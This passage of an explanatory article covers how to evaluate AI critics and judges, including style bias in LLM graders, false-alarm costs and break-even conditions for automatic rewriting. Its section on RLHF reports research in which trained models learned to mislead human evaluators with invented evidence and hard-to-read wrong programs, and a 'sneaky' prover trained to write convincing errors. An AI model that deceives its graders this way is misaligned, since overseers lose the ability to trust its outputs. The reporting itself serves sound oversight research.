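A tie counted as half a win. The more usual 95% intervals would be about twice as wide, but all three would still lie above 50%. Preference reflects qualities besides accuracy, and style can sway graders.

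On planted bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. Its lead was smaller on natural bugs, probably for two reasons. People had already caught those bugs, so the human reviewers had an easier task. CriticGPT had also trained mostly on planted bugs, and McAleese and colleagues found that without its search procedure, it learned to leave out many types of error that were rarer among planted bugs. A developer who trains a critic on planted errors should therefore also test it on natural ones.

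### Trading recall against precision

CriticGPT invented problems and raised nitpicks less often than ChatGPT but much more often than people did. Critiques with more comments caught more bugs and also contained more of these spurious complaints. The researchers controlled the balance with a search:

1. The critic must quote a passage from the answer and comment on it. It writes four versions.
2. A reward model, trained to predict contractors' ratings, picks the best two.
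3. The critic extends each of these with another quoted passage and comment, again in four versions. After four rounds there are 28 candidates.
4. The system selects the candidate with the highest value of: reward score + length modifier × number of quoted passages.

Suppose one candidate critique has three comments and a reward score of 2.0, and another has five comments and a reward score of 1.4. With a length modifier of 0.1, the shorter critique scores higher, 2.3 to 1.9, but with a modifier of 0.5, the longer one does, 3.9 to 3.5. The four settings in the study averaged two, three, four and five comments, and the standard setting was the one that averaged four.

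A developer can adjust this balance without retraining the critic. McAleese and colleagues couldn't determine which setting would be best for training ChatGPT, because they would have had to collect separate ratings for each one.

### People working with the critic

Some contractors started from a critique that CriticGPT had written. They often kept its comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often edited them or added their own. The resulting critiques were more comprehensive than those contractors wrote alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented problems and nitpicks than CriticGPT's, so the contractors seem to have helped mainly by removing bad comments.

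Better critiques didn't always lead to better decisions. In another experiment, contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed. They had 20 minutes to pick the correct one and couldn't run the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic, without the search, made no significant difference. The researchers suspect the bugs were too hard for the critic, because they had sampled many solutions to find such difficult pairs but only one critique per solution. To learn whether a critic helps people, a tester should measure their final decisions as well as the critiques.

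OpenAI also acknowledged that the answers were short and that CriticGPT handled only errors that a comment could point to in one place. OpenAI didn't release its test data. Later researchers have built their own, including the annotated errors in *FindTheFlaws* (2025), and have looked for ways to score critiques that don't depend on which one a person prefers.

### Scoring a critique by its correction

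Many benchmarks score a critique by its verdict, so a critic that calls a wrong answer wrong gets full marks even if its explanation is nonsense. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RealCritic*, had people assess critiques from one such benchmark. The verdict was right in 81.3% of the critiques, but about a third of those were low quality. Another 14.6% of all the critiques were high quality despite a wrong verdict. Scoring by verdict therefore misjudged about 41% of the critiques.

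RealCritic scores a critic on the corrections it writes. The critic reads a question and a proposed solution, writes a critique, and then writes a corrected solution. The critic scores a point if the corrected answer is right. The test covers 2,093 solutions to math and science problems. About half of the solutions are right, so a critic that approved everything would score about 50%.

| Model | Correcting other models' solutions | Solving the problems from scratch | Correcting its own solutions |
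|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 65.6% | 59.3% | 62.6% |
| Mistral Large | 61.0% | 58.9% | 57.1% |
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 58.6% | 54.1% |

All six models in the study scored above 50% on other models' solutions, but only o1-mini improved its own. The other five changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o reached the right answer in only 30.5% of its corrections to other models' solutions, which is lower than it would have scored by approving every solution.

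The design's main weakness is that the same model writes the critique and the correction. A strong model could ignore the proposed solution, solve the problem afresh and score well without any skill as a critic. GPT-4o would have scored higher by doing this. Tang and colleagues tried to prevent it with their prompt and a check of the outputs, but the score still depends on both critiquing and problem-solving ability.

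To compare critics for discharge notes, a tester could give each critic's comments to the same reviser and count the errors the reviser removes and adds. The test should include a control in which the reviser gets no critique.

### Separating verdicts from advice

*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) kept the reviser fixed. One model answered a mathematics problem, a second criticised the answer, and the first revised it. The paper separately measured how often the critic's verdict was right and how often the revised answer was right. It also counted wrong answers that became right and right answers that became wrong.

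A critic's judgments of right answers and wrong answers need to be measured separately, because critics trained only on the revised answers got better at one and worse at the other. A critic rewarded whenever the revised answer was right became too cautious and left errors in place. A critic rewarded mostly for turning wrong answers into right ones became too aggressive and damaged right answers.

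Critique-RL therefore trains the critic in two stages. The critic first earns rewards only for correct verdicts. It then earns rewards for correct revisions, plus a smaller one for correct verdicts so that it doesn't lose the skill. These are the results on MATH, a set of competition problems, with Qwen2.5-3B as both the answering model and the critic:

| Critic | Correct verdicts | Correct answers after revision |
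|---|---|---|
| None | | 36.9% |
| Trained on example critiques | 66.5% | 44.2% |
| CTRL, with rewards only for revisions | 69.3% | 46.1% |
| Critique-RL | 82.8% | 48.6% |

Critique-RL's verdicts were 13.5 points more accurate than CTRL's, but its revised answers were only 2.5 points better. Knowing that an answer is wrong evidently helps little if neither the critic nor the answering model can find the right one. Xi and colleagues also tested the advice separately by telling the system which answers were wrong. Critique-RL still did best, so its advice had improved too.

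A critic that called every answer wrong would have scored 63.1% in the verdict column, because 63.1% of the original answers were wrong. The critic trained on example critiques scored only 3.4 points above that baseline.

### Can weak models check strong ones?

The same problem affects a result from Marro and colleagues. In their benchmark, eight models wrote mathematics questions, answered one another's questions and criticised the answers. In an analysis added after the main experiments, the researchers treated the judgments of a stronger model, GPT-5.4, as correct. Depending on the model, GPT-5.4 judged 16% to 99% of its answers correct and agreed with 88% to 96% of its verdicts on other answers. For GPT-3.5, these figures were 15.7% and 95.3%. The researchers conclude that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them.

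If a test has far more right answers than wrong ones, or the reverse, a critic could agree with the truth most of the time without any skill. For example, if 950 of 1,000 answers are right, a critic that approves everything agrees with the truth 95% of the time and finds none of the 50 errors.

The study's own numbers allow a check, because it also reports each critic's F1 score:

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

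TP counts the cases in which the critic and GPT-5.4 both give the verdict that the score treats as positive, and FP and FN count their disagreements. F1 leaves out the cases in which both give the opposite verdict, but the agreement rate includes them. If there were no such cases, F1 would depend only on the agreement rate, a:

F1 = 2a / (1 + a)

| Critic | Agreement | F1 from this formula | Reported F1 |
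|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.953 | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| GPT-4o | 0.883 | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.946 | 0.972 | 0.972 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.944 | 0.971 | 0.970 |

The formula matches the reported F1 to within about 0.001 for all eight models. Allowing for rounding, GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.4 both gave the less common verdict in at most about 3% of cases. A program that always gave the more common verdict would therefore have agreed with GPT-5.4 at least 92% of the time.

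GPT-3.5's 95% agreement rate has two likely explanations. Nearly all the cases may have had the same correct verdict, in which case the rate shows very little. Or the analysis may have covered only critiques that alleged an error, so the rate measures precision, the share of GPT-3.5's flags that were right. Precision of 95% would be impressive, but it wouldn't show how many errors GPT-3.5 missed. Under either explanation, the rate doesn't support the claim that weak models catch most errors.

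Another analysis in the study gives direct evidence of missed errors. GPT-5.4 compared pairs of answers to the same question that had both survived criticism, and judged 4.2% of the pairs incompatible, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was probably wrong. The share was 14.5% to 18.3% when one of the answers came from GPT-3.5, and at most 0.4% when both came from the four strongest models. This method needs no answer key, but it can't detect an error that both models make.

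A tester can avoid the problem by reporting recall and the false-alarm rate separately, or by using balanced accuracy, on which a critic that always gives the same verdict scores 50%.

### Scoring a style critic

A style critic has no complete answer key, but a tester can plant violations of the clearer rules. If the rubric bans sentences longer than 25 words, the tester can join two short sentences and see whether the critic objects. For the vaguer rules, the test has to rely on readers:

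1. Have a reviser apply the critic's suggestions to a set of drafts.
2. Have the same reviser improve the same drafts without the critic, following a plain instruction to make them clearer.
3. Show raters two versions side by side, in random order and without labels. Ask which they prefer and allow ties.
4. Give each pair to at least two raters and measure their agreement.
5. Compare the claims in each revision with those in its draft, and count a win only if they match.

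Comparing the result with the version from step 2 shows whether the critic helped or any rewrite would have done as well. Raters should resemble the intended readers. For a discharge note, for example, patients should judge the readability and clinicians should check the claims.

Step 5 can change the result considerably. Suppose raters prefer the revision in 140 of 200 pairs, a win rate of 70%. If 30 of the preferred revisions altered a claim, only 110 wins remain, or 55% of the 200 pairs. The tester should report both numbers, because the gap shows how much of the apparent improvement came with a change in meaning.

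With several critics to compare, a tester can fit a score to each one instead of testing every pair equally often. McAleese and colleagues used Elo scores, which come from chess. If two critics have scores A and B, the estimated chance that a rater prefers the first is:

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

A lead of 100 points corresponds to a preference rate of 64%.

Krippendorff's alpha, which earlier studies used to measure agreement between raters, is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 when raters always agree and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. A low value may mean the question is vague or readers have different tastes. In the CriticGPT study, contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, but agreed more when they had a description of a known bug. Style raters may also agree more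 on specific questions, such as which version has fewer words that a patient would need to look up.

### Validating an LLM judge

Scoring critiques by hand is slow. The mathematicians and computer scientists who settled disputes for Marro and colleagues spent about 90 hours on the work. If that covers all 186 disputes in the project, each took about half an hour. Many testers therefore use an LLM judge to score the flags, but they need to check it against people first:

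1. Draw a random sample of flags from every critic and every type of error.
2. Have two people label each flag without seeing the judge's verdict, and have a third settle disagreements.
3. Measure how often the judge accepts genuine flags and, separately, how often it accepts invented ones.
4. Compare the judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with one another.
5. Repeat the check whenever the judge's model or prompt changes.

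A judge's errors can shrink the measured gap between a good critic and a bad one. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of genuine flags and 20% of invented ones. If 80 of critic A's 100 flags are genuine and 50 of critic B's 100 are, the judge accepts 76 of A's and 55 of B's. The true gap is 30 points, but the measured gap is 21. The measured gap could also grow or reverse if the judge treats the two critics' writing differently, so the sample should include flags from both.

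The sample also needs enough bad flags. In the main experiment by Marro and colleagues, panels of model judges unanimously upheld 566 critiques and rejected only 10, so a judge that accepted every critique would have matched the panels on 98% of them. A tester can plant bad flags by writing critiques that report faults the text doesn't contain.

When the judges on the panel disagreed, a person reviewed the dispute. This directed human effort to the hardest cases, but people never reviewed the unanimous verdicts, so a mistake that every judge made would have gone unnoticed. A tester should also have people review a random sample of unanimous verdicts.

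The judge's explanations are also worth reading. In one dispute, GPT-3.5 wrote that the critique was valid but chose the label for a mistaken critique. A program that collected only the labels would have recorded the critique as mistaken.

Stable rankings are weak evidence that a judge is accurate. When models as weak as GPT-3.5 replaced the human judges, the ranking of the eight answering models barely changed. But people had decided only 61 disputes in the main experiment, while the ranking used 1,897 outcomes, so even a poor substitute would have had little effect on the ranking.

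## How style affects people and models that grade accuracy

A style critic's revisions can raise a text's accuracy score without reducing the number of errors. Checking claims takes time, while tidiness and fluency are easy to see at a glance, so a hurried grader may judge accuracy by style. A model trained on such grades can learn to do the same.

In a hypothetical test, a judge with the hospital record rates four versions of the discharge note for accuracy on a scale of 1 to 10. The versions differ only in the dose of apixaban and how polished the wording is.

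| | Stiff wording | Polished wording | Gain from polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct dose | 6 | 9 | +3 |
| Wrong dose | 3 | 7 | +4 |
| Gain from the correct dose | +3 | +2 | |

A good judge of accuracy would give both notes in each row the same score. This judge adds an average of 3.5 points for polish and 2.5 for the correct dose, so it rates the polished wrong note above the stiff correct one. A developer who tested only a draft with the wrong dose and its polished revision would see the score rise from 3 to 7, and could easily conclude that the style critic had made the note more accurate.

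### Early experiments

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 versions that differed in factual errors, language errors and length. They corrected by hand any answers that didn't fit the plan. Then 377 crowd workers, 20 experts with advanced degrees, GPT-4 and Claude-1 compared the answers in pairs. These are some of the resulting Elo scores:

| Answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
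|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Correct, about 100 words, bad grammar | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |
| About three minor factual errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| About three major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |

The major errors were obvious, such as one answer's recommendation to drink ten cups of coffee a day to reduce stress. By the Elo formula, the crowd workers' scores imply that they would prefer a correct answer to one with major errors only about 59% of the time, compared with 83% for the experts and 97% for GPT-4.

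GPT-4 could therefore detect the errors when the language was equally good. But it rated fluent answers with major errors above correct answers with bad grammar, while the experts did not. It also preferred answers with three minor errors to correct answers half as long. Its prompt included an instruction to consider the level of detail, so this preference isn't necessarily a mistake, but it means the overall score is not a measure of accuracy. The experts' scores are rough because they judged only 200 of the 5,280 pairs.

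In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) altered one chatbot's answers to a standard set of 500 questions and had GPT-4o-mini judge them against another model's answers. In one version they changed an important fact in each answer, for example by turning "always" into "never". For the other versions, they had a model rewrite the answers and told it to keep every factual claim. The wrong facts lowered the chatbot's score by 13%, compressing the answers lowered it by 63%, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%.

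The comparison is uneven because the sarcasm affected every sentence, while the factual change affected only one point. Compression may also have removed useful detail. Even so, a developer who relied on this judge would learn to correct tone before factual errors.

Feuer and colleagues also asked four judges to rate each answer's style, correctness, completeness, safety and conciseness, and to give it an overall score. Across the chatbots they compared, the style ratings had an average correlation of 0.999 with the overall scores, against 0.881 for correctness. The judges gave all these ratings in one pass, so a general impression of each answer may have influenced every rating.

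### Newer judges and reward models

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five models as judges on pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Other pairs contained an answer and an expanded version about 2.8 times as long. In the table, 0 means no preference and 1 means the judge always chose the formatted or longer answer.

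| Judge | Preference for Markdown | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Two people who judged 30 of the formatting pairs chose Markdown 57% of the time on average. Four of the five models chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs, so readability alone probably doesn't explain their preference, though the human sample is tiny. The preference for length has limits. When the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. Newer models have replaced most of these judges and may have different preferences.

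Neither answer in Soumik's formatting pairs was wrong, so the test doesn't show that formatting leads a judge to accept errors. *RM-Bench* tests reward models on pairs in which style and content can conflict. As *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains, the benchmark has a better and a worse answer to each prompt, each written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown. This gives nine pairs per prompt. The better answer has the more elaborate style in the easy pairs, the same style in the normal pairs, and the less elaborate style in the hard pairs. A reward model that relies on style does well on the easy pairs and badly on the hard ones.

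*RM-Bench* (2024) tested nearly 40 reward models and found that even the best struggled to beat chance on pairs where the wrong answer had the more appealing style. Reward models have changed since then, but researchers were still using these pairs to test remedies in September 2026.

In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) varied both the style and the substance of 600 research ideas. They used DeepSeek-V3 to write versions with grander claims or more confident wording, and others with the supporting substance removed, a logical flaw added or more detail included. LLM judges scored the idea with stronger substance higher in 50.4% of pairs, and in 55.4% of pairs where the weaker idea also had the more persuasive wording.

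The measure counts a tie as a failure, so these results could look like guessing because the judges often gave both versions the same score. That would still make them poor at recognising substance.

Ji and colleagues then added a small model that identified each text's style for the judge, with a warning not to reward that style. The two figures rose to 75.9% and 89.9%. The average effect of style on the scores changed much less, falling from 0.566 to 0.501. The judge had mainly become better at recognising substance, which matters more here than insensitivity to style, because a judge that gave every idea the same score would be insensitive to style but useless.

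Some style effects are small. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models favour text that resembles a particular language model's writing. Such resemblance accounted for about 1% of the variation in the reward rankings on average, and for 4% to 16% with individual models.

### Citations as decoration

People also respond to signs of accuracy that they don't check. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed votes by users who compared answers from search assistants, and estimated how much each type of citation affected an answer's chance of winning. The coefficient was 0.29 for citations that supported the claim beside them and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

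Other readers were better at telling good citations from bad ones. In *SciArena* (2025), which covers questions about scientific literature, readers preferred answers with supporting citations and marked down answers with irrelevant ones. Length also influenced them less than in Search Arena (a coefficient of 0.141 against 0.33). *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people penalised answers whose citations didn't match their reference lists.

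The difference may come from the users, the topics or the way each project collected votes. None of the three studies varied citations while holding the rest of the answer fixed, so they are weaker evidence of cause than the experiments above. They still suggest that a fact-checking critic should open each cited source, because many readers won't.

### Approval without accuracy

If graders reward convincing errors, training a model on their grades can make its errors more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a reward model imitating them, rate highly.

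The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model for each of two tasks. The first task was to answer questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for the choice. The second was to write short programs. For the question task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and one on general chatbot preferences. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

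Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program. Neither group knew whether the model had produced an output before or after training. The last column covers only items that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
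|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct than before. With the first reward model, evaluators were wrong more than 50% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model, so they weren't putting in less effort.

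Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

The study doesn't isolate the effect of style, because training changed the arguments as well as their wording. The trained model invented more plausible evidence, contradicted itself less and made subtler errors of reasoning. Its incorrect programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complex structure. Evaluators couldn't follow the logic, so they relied on a few tests of their own, which the programs often passed.

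The models were small even for 2024, and the evaluators would probably have caught more errors without time limits. The result still matters for anyone who tunes a style critic on readers' preferences, because approval can rise while accuracy stays the same. Besides asking people which outputs they prefer, the developer needs to check a sample against trusted answers.

### Writing that is easier to check

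The unreadable programs also support the opposite case, that clear writing helps people find errors. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this directly on grade-school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained a model only to reach the right answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), contractors with 45 seconds per solution made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as they did judging less optimised ones.

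The researchers' alternative was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier:

1. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. The prover writes solutions in one of two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect ones that do.
3. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and start another round, so the same tricks become less likely to work.

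Training made the helpful prover more accurate, and contractors could check its solutions about as well as the original ones. But its accuracy rose only half as much as that of a model trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the helpful prover's accuracy at about 60% and the other model's at about 80%.

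The game also produced a sneaky prover that was good at writing convincing errors. Contractors became worse at catching its mistakes over successive rounds, although the researchers warn that this part of the study had design flaws. In another version, the prover had no assigned role and was rewarded only for convincing the verifier. Its accuracy eventually collapsed in each round, and a pilot with similar flaws found no significant improvement in people's ability to check its solutions. Clear writing therefore seems to help when the training also rewards correct answers.

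Kim and Lee tried to avoid losing accuracy by using two models. One learns to solve the problem, and the other rewrites the solution in a form that a verifier can check, with a penalty if it changes the answer. The solver scored 57.0% and the rewritten solutions 56.9%, whereas their own version of the original game scored 22.3%. They didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. The penalty covers only the final answer, so the rewriting model could still change a step in the reasoning. The result gives builders of critics a reason to settle the facts first and then let a separate reviser improve the wording, provided something checks that the revision keeps the meaning.

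### Hedges and readers' trust

Hedging can help readers if it marks the claims most likely to be wrong. If a discharge note gives the dose plainly but describes the pneumonia as "possible," the patient can see which statement could change. If a model hedges every sentence, readers may trust its correct claims less and still not know which claims to check.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) randomly assigned hedged, neutral or confident wording to explanations, whether or not they contained errors. Tone therefore did not predict accuracy, so readers who trust the confident explanations more are making a mistake. The study cites earlier research in which hedges lowered people's trust and confident wording raised it, even for wrong answers.

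Those findings show that tone affects trust, but not that hedges improve decisions. A study testing whether they do would use hedges that appear more often on wrong claims than on correct ones. It would measure how often readers accept each kind of claim separately, because a hedge that lowers both rates equally has only made readers more suspicious.

Readers may also differ from one another in how they interpret hedges. Belem and colleagues asked people which of two texts expressed a claim more confidently. They admitted only people who had agreed with the majority on at least four of five practice comparisons. This screened out people with unusual interpretations, so ordinary readers may vary more than the participants did. A hedge that gives its reason, such as "the X-ray was unclear", may be easier to interpret than "possibly", but a builder would need to test this with the intended readers.

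### Keeping style out of an accuracy score

The simplest control is to score facts and style in separate passes. The first grader gets the reference and the atomic claims, with their hedges but without the original formatting, and marks each claim as right or wrong. The second gets the full text and rates only its style. The tester should report the two scores separately, because in a combined score good style can offset a factual error such as a wrong dose.

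When Wu and Aji asked GPT-4 and crowd workers to rate accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, GPT-4's evaluations improved significantly, particularly on accuracy. The crowd workers' evaluations didn't, presumably because the workers still weren't checking the facts.

The tester should also build pairs that differ only in content or only in style, as in the invented table. To make a style pair, a reviser polishes the text and a claim comparison confirms that its meaning hasn't changed. To make a content pair, the tester changes one fact and leaves the rest of the wording alone. Several further checks are useful:

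- **Start from correct judgments.** *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measures bias only on items that the judge first got right. If a change of style then makes the judge wrong, ordinary inability to answer the question is a less likely explanation.
- **Look for clues in the style.** *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) trains simple classifiers on features such as sentence length, punctuation and the frequency of common function words. If such a classifier can pick out the correct answers in a test set, a judge could do so without checking any facts.
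- **Include natural text.** *BiasReducer* (2026) adds 1,000 real pairs of chatbot answers in which style conflicts with users' preferences. Nobody rewrote them for the test, but the labels record what users preferred and not which answer was accurate.

If the evaluation relies on preferences, the tester can adjust for length with a statistical model:

log-odds that A beats B = (quality of A − quality of B) + γ × (length of A − length of B)

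The model estimates γ, the advantage that comes with extra length, together with the quality scores. The tester can then compare critics as if their outputs were equally long, and can add similar terms for headings, lists and bold text. Adjusting for length can overcorrect, because a complete answer often has to be longer than an incomplete one. For formatting, converting every text to plain prose before grading is simpler.

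A better prompt may not remove the bias. Soumik combined a rubric and step-by-step reasoning with a second judgment that saw the answers in reverse order, which raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences by 11.5 percentage points. But people's preferences can also reflect style, so closer agreement doesn't show that the judge assesses accuracy better.

Finally, the test should include polished wrong answers and plain correct ones. Some of the wrong answers should contain errors that a model made naturally, not on instruction. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models had more trouble with natural errors than with subtle errors made on instruction. Wen and colleagues saw a similar gap with a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect on a model trained to write flawed code, but hardly better than chance on their RLHF models.

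The tester can collect wrong answers from the generator's output, have a reviser polish a copy of each, and confirm that the copy is still wrong. A grader that judges only accuracy should approve the same share of originals and polished copies. If it approves 20% of the originals and 35% of the polished copies, part of any increase in its scores after a style revision may be due to polish alone.

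## Counting false alarms and cost

A critic can do well in testing and still produce mostly false alarms in use, because test sets usually contain many wrong claims while a good generator's text contains few.

### Why most flags can be false

Suppose a critic with 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate checks 10,000 claims, 3% of which are wrong. It flags 240 of the 300 wrong claims and 485 of the 9,700 correct ones, so its precision is 240/725, or 33%. On a test set in which half the claims were wrong, the same critic's precision would be 94%.

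Finding every error would raise the precision only to 38%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise it to 71%.

The table shows this critic at two error rates and two false-alarm rates. The last column assumes that a reviser acts on every flag without a human check. It also assumes that the reviser fixes 70% of the flagged errors and introduces errors into 10% of the flagged claims that were correct.

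| Error rate before review | False-alarm rate | Genuine flags | False flags | Precision | Errors before and after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | 240 | 485 | 33% | 300 → 181 |
| 3% | 1% | 240 | 97 | 71% | 300 → 142 |
| 0.5% | 5% | 40 | 498 | 7% | 50 → 72 |
| 0.5% | 1% | 40 | 100 | 29% | 50 → 32 |

In the first row, the reviser repairs 168 errors and adds about 49. In the third, it repairs 28 and adds about 50, so the text ends up with more errors. The critic and the reviser are as good in the third row as in the first.

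A developer therefore needs to know the generator's error rate before switching on automatic rewriting. Checking 1,000 randomly chosen claims by hand would find about 30 errors if the error rate is 3% and about five if it is 0.5%, which is enough to tell the two rates apart.

Some false alarms come from errors or mismatches in the reference data a critic checks against. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) describes a critic that checks claims about chemicals and materials against databases. When it compared band gaps, an electrical property of materials, with a single database, it flagged 116 values, of which 107 were correct. The database held calculated band gaps, which run 1 to 2 electronvolts below the measured values that the language models had given. When the researchers accepted either kind of value, the apparent error rate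 fell from 34.6% to zero. If false alarms cluster on one type of claim, a developer should check the reference data before adjusting the critic.

### The break-even condition

Five quantities determine whether automatic rewriting removes more errors than it adds:

- p is the error rate before review.
- r is the critic's recall.
- f is the share of correctly flagged errors that the reviser repairs.
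- a is the false-alarm rate.
- s is the share of wrongly flagged claims that the reviser spoils.

A claim is wrong with probability p, and the system then flags and repairs it with probability r·f. It is correct with probability 1 − p, and the system then flags and spoils it with probability a·s. Rewriting therefore reduces the number of errors only if:

p·r·f > (1 − p)·a·s

Solving for p gives the break-even error rate:

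p > a·s / (r·f + a·s)

With the numbers above, the break-even rate is 0.005 / 0.565, or about 0.9%. Below that rate, the generator's text is better left alone. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% lowers the break-even rate to about 0.2%.

The same condition has a simpler form for a critic already in use:

precision > s / (f + s)

Here the threshold is 0.1 / 0.8, or 12.5%. A developer can check this by labelling a sample of flags and seeing what the reviser did with each, without having to find the errors the critic missed.

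Both forms weight all errors equally. If a new error does twice as much harm as the average error removed, the developer should double s, which raises the break-even error rate to about 1.8%.

Polat and colleagues derive the same condition and test part of it. Of the molecular formulas their models gave, 22% were wrong. The critic caught 82% of these errors, and the models repaired 97% of the errors it caught. These rates predict a final error rate of 4.5%, close to the observed 4%. The prediction ignores spoiled answers, so the comparison tests only the gain.

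The losses appeared when the models had little to correct. In one test, GPT-5.5 correctly gave all 35 physical constants by itself, but only 94.3% of them after checking. A drop this small could be chance, but every answer the two strongest models spoiled followed a false flag. Correcting an outdated reference value removed this damage.

### Measured rates of repair and damage

Many studies report only how often a wrong answer became right and how often a right answer became wrong. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, calls these the correction rate and the corruption rate. They correspond to r·f and a·s in the notation above, so the break-even error rate is the corruption rate divided by the sum of the two rates.

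The table applies this to two sets of results. The first two rows come from *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet revised its answers to difficult questions. In Chain-of-Verification, the model writes and answers questions to check its answer, while RARR searches for outside evidence. The last two rows come from Reitich's experiment with 500 arithmetic problems, in which one small model solved each problem again after reading another's solution.

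| Revision method | Wrong answers made right | Right answers made wrong | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-Verification | 40.8% | 7.5% | 16% |
| RARR | 47.1% | 4.5% | 9% |
| Llama 3.2 reads Mistral's solution | 39.5% | 27.2% | 41% |
| Mistral reads Llama 3.2's solution | 80.4% | 5.8% | 7% |

Llama had an error rate of 16% before it read Mistral's solutions, well below the break-even rate, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. Mistral started with an error rate of 65%, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. These break-even rates are much higher than the 0.9% in the invented example because the methods damaged far more correct answers. The rates are for whole answers, so a developer can't apply them directly to single claims.

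A critic has little room to improve an accurate generator's answers. For review to break even, the correction rate must be three times the corruption rate when the generator is 75% accurate, and 19 times when it is 95% accurate. Reitich applies this to an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 maths problems and its score fell from 191 to 183. Only nine answers were wrong before the review, which must have spoiled at least eight correct ones. When the experimenters let GPT-4 revise only the answers they knew were wrong, the score rose to 195.

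Extra advice can also increase the damage. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. When the prompt also included material written by Mistral, it broke 100. The 357 programs were the successes from 960 tasks. Revising all 960 would still have increased the number of passing programs if Llama had repaired more than 28 of the 603 failures, or more than 100 with Mistral's material, but Reitich's experiment measured only how many working programs broke.

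A better generator may also make errors that are harder to repair. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) measured how often models corrected their own errors on a set of maths problems. GPT-3.5 was 66% accurate and corrected 26.8% of its errors, while DeepSeek was 94% accurate and corrected 16.7%. DeepSeek made only about 30 errors and corrected about five of them, so the difference could easily be chance.

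*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) found that self-correction improved the combined results of several models on every benchmark tested. Gemini Pro, which already gave strong first answers, gained only modestly on two hard benchmarks. In a word game, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its first answer about 99% of the time and did worse. A very high revision rate is a useful warning because a developer can measure it without knowing which answers are right.

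Repeating the process can't bring the error rate below the break-even point if the rates stay the same. In the first row of the invented table, further rounds would reduce the errors from 181 to 129 and then 106, with a limit of about 88. If there were 50 errors to start with, the number would rise towards the same limit. Real results are likely to be worse, because the errors left after one round are the ones the critic tends to miss. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that when models checked their own answers over several rounds, they mostly broke more answers than they fixed.

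### Restricting where a critic acts

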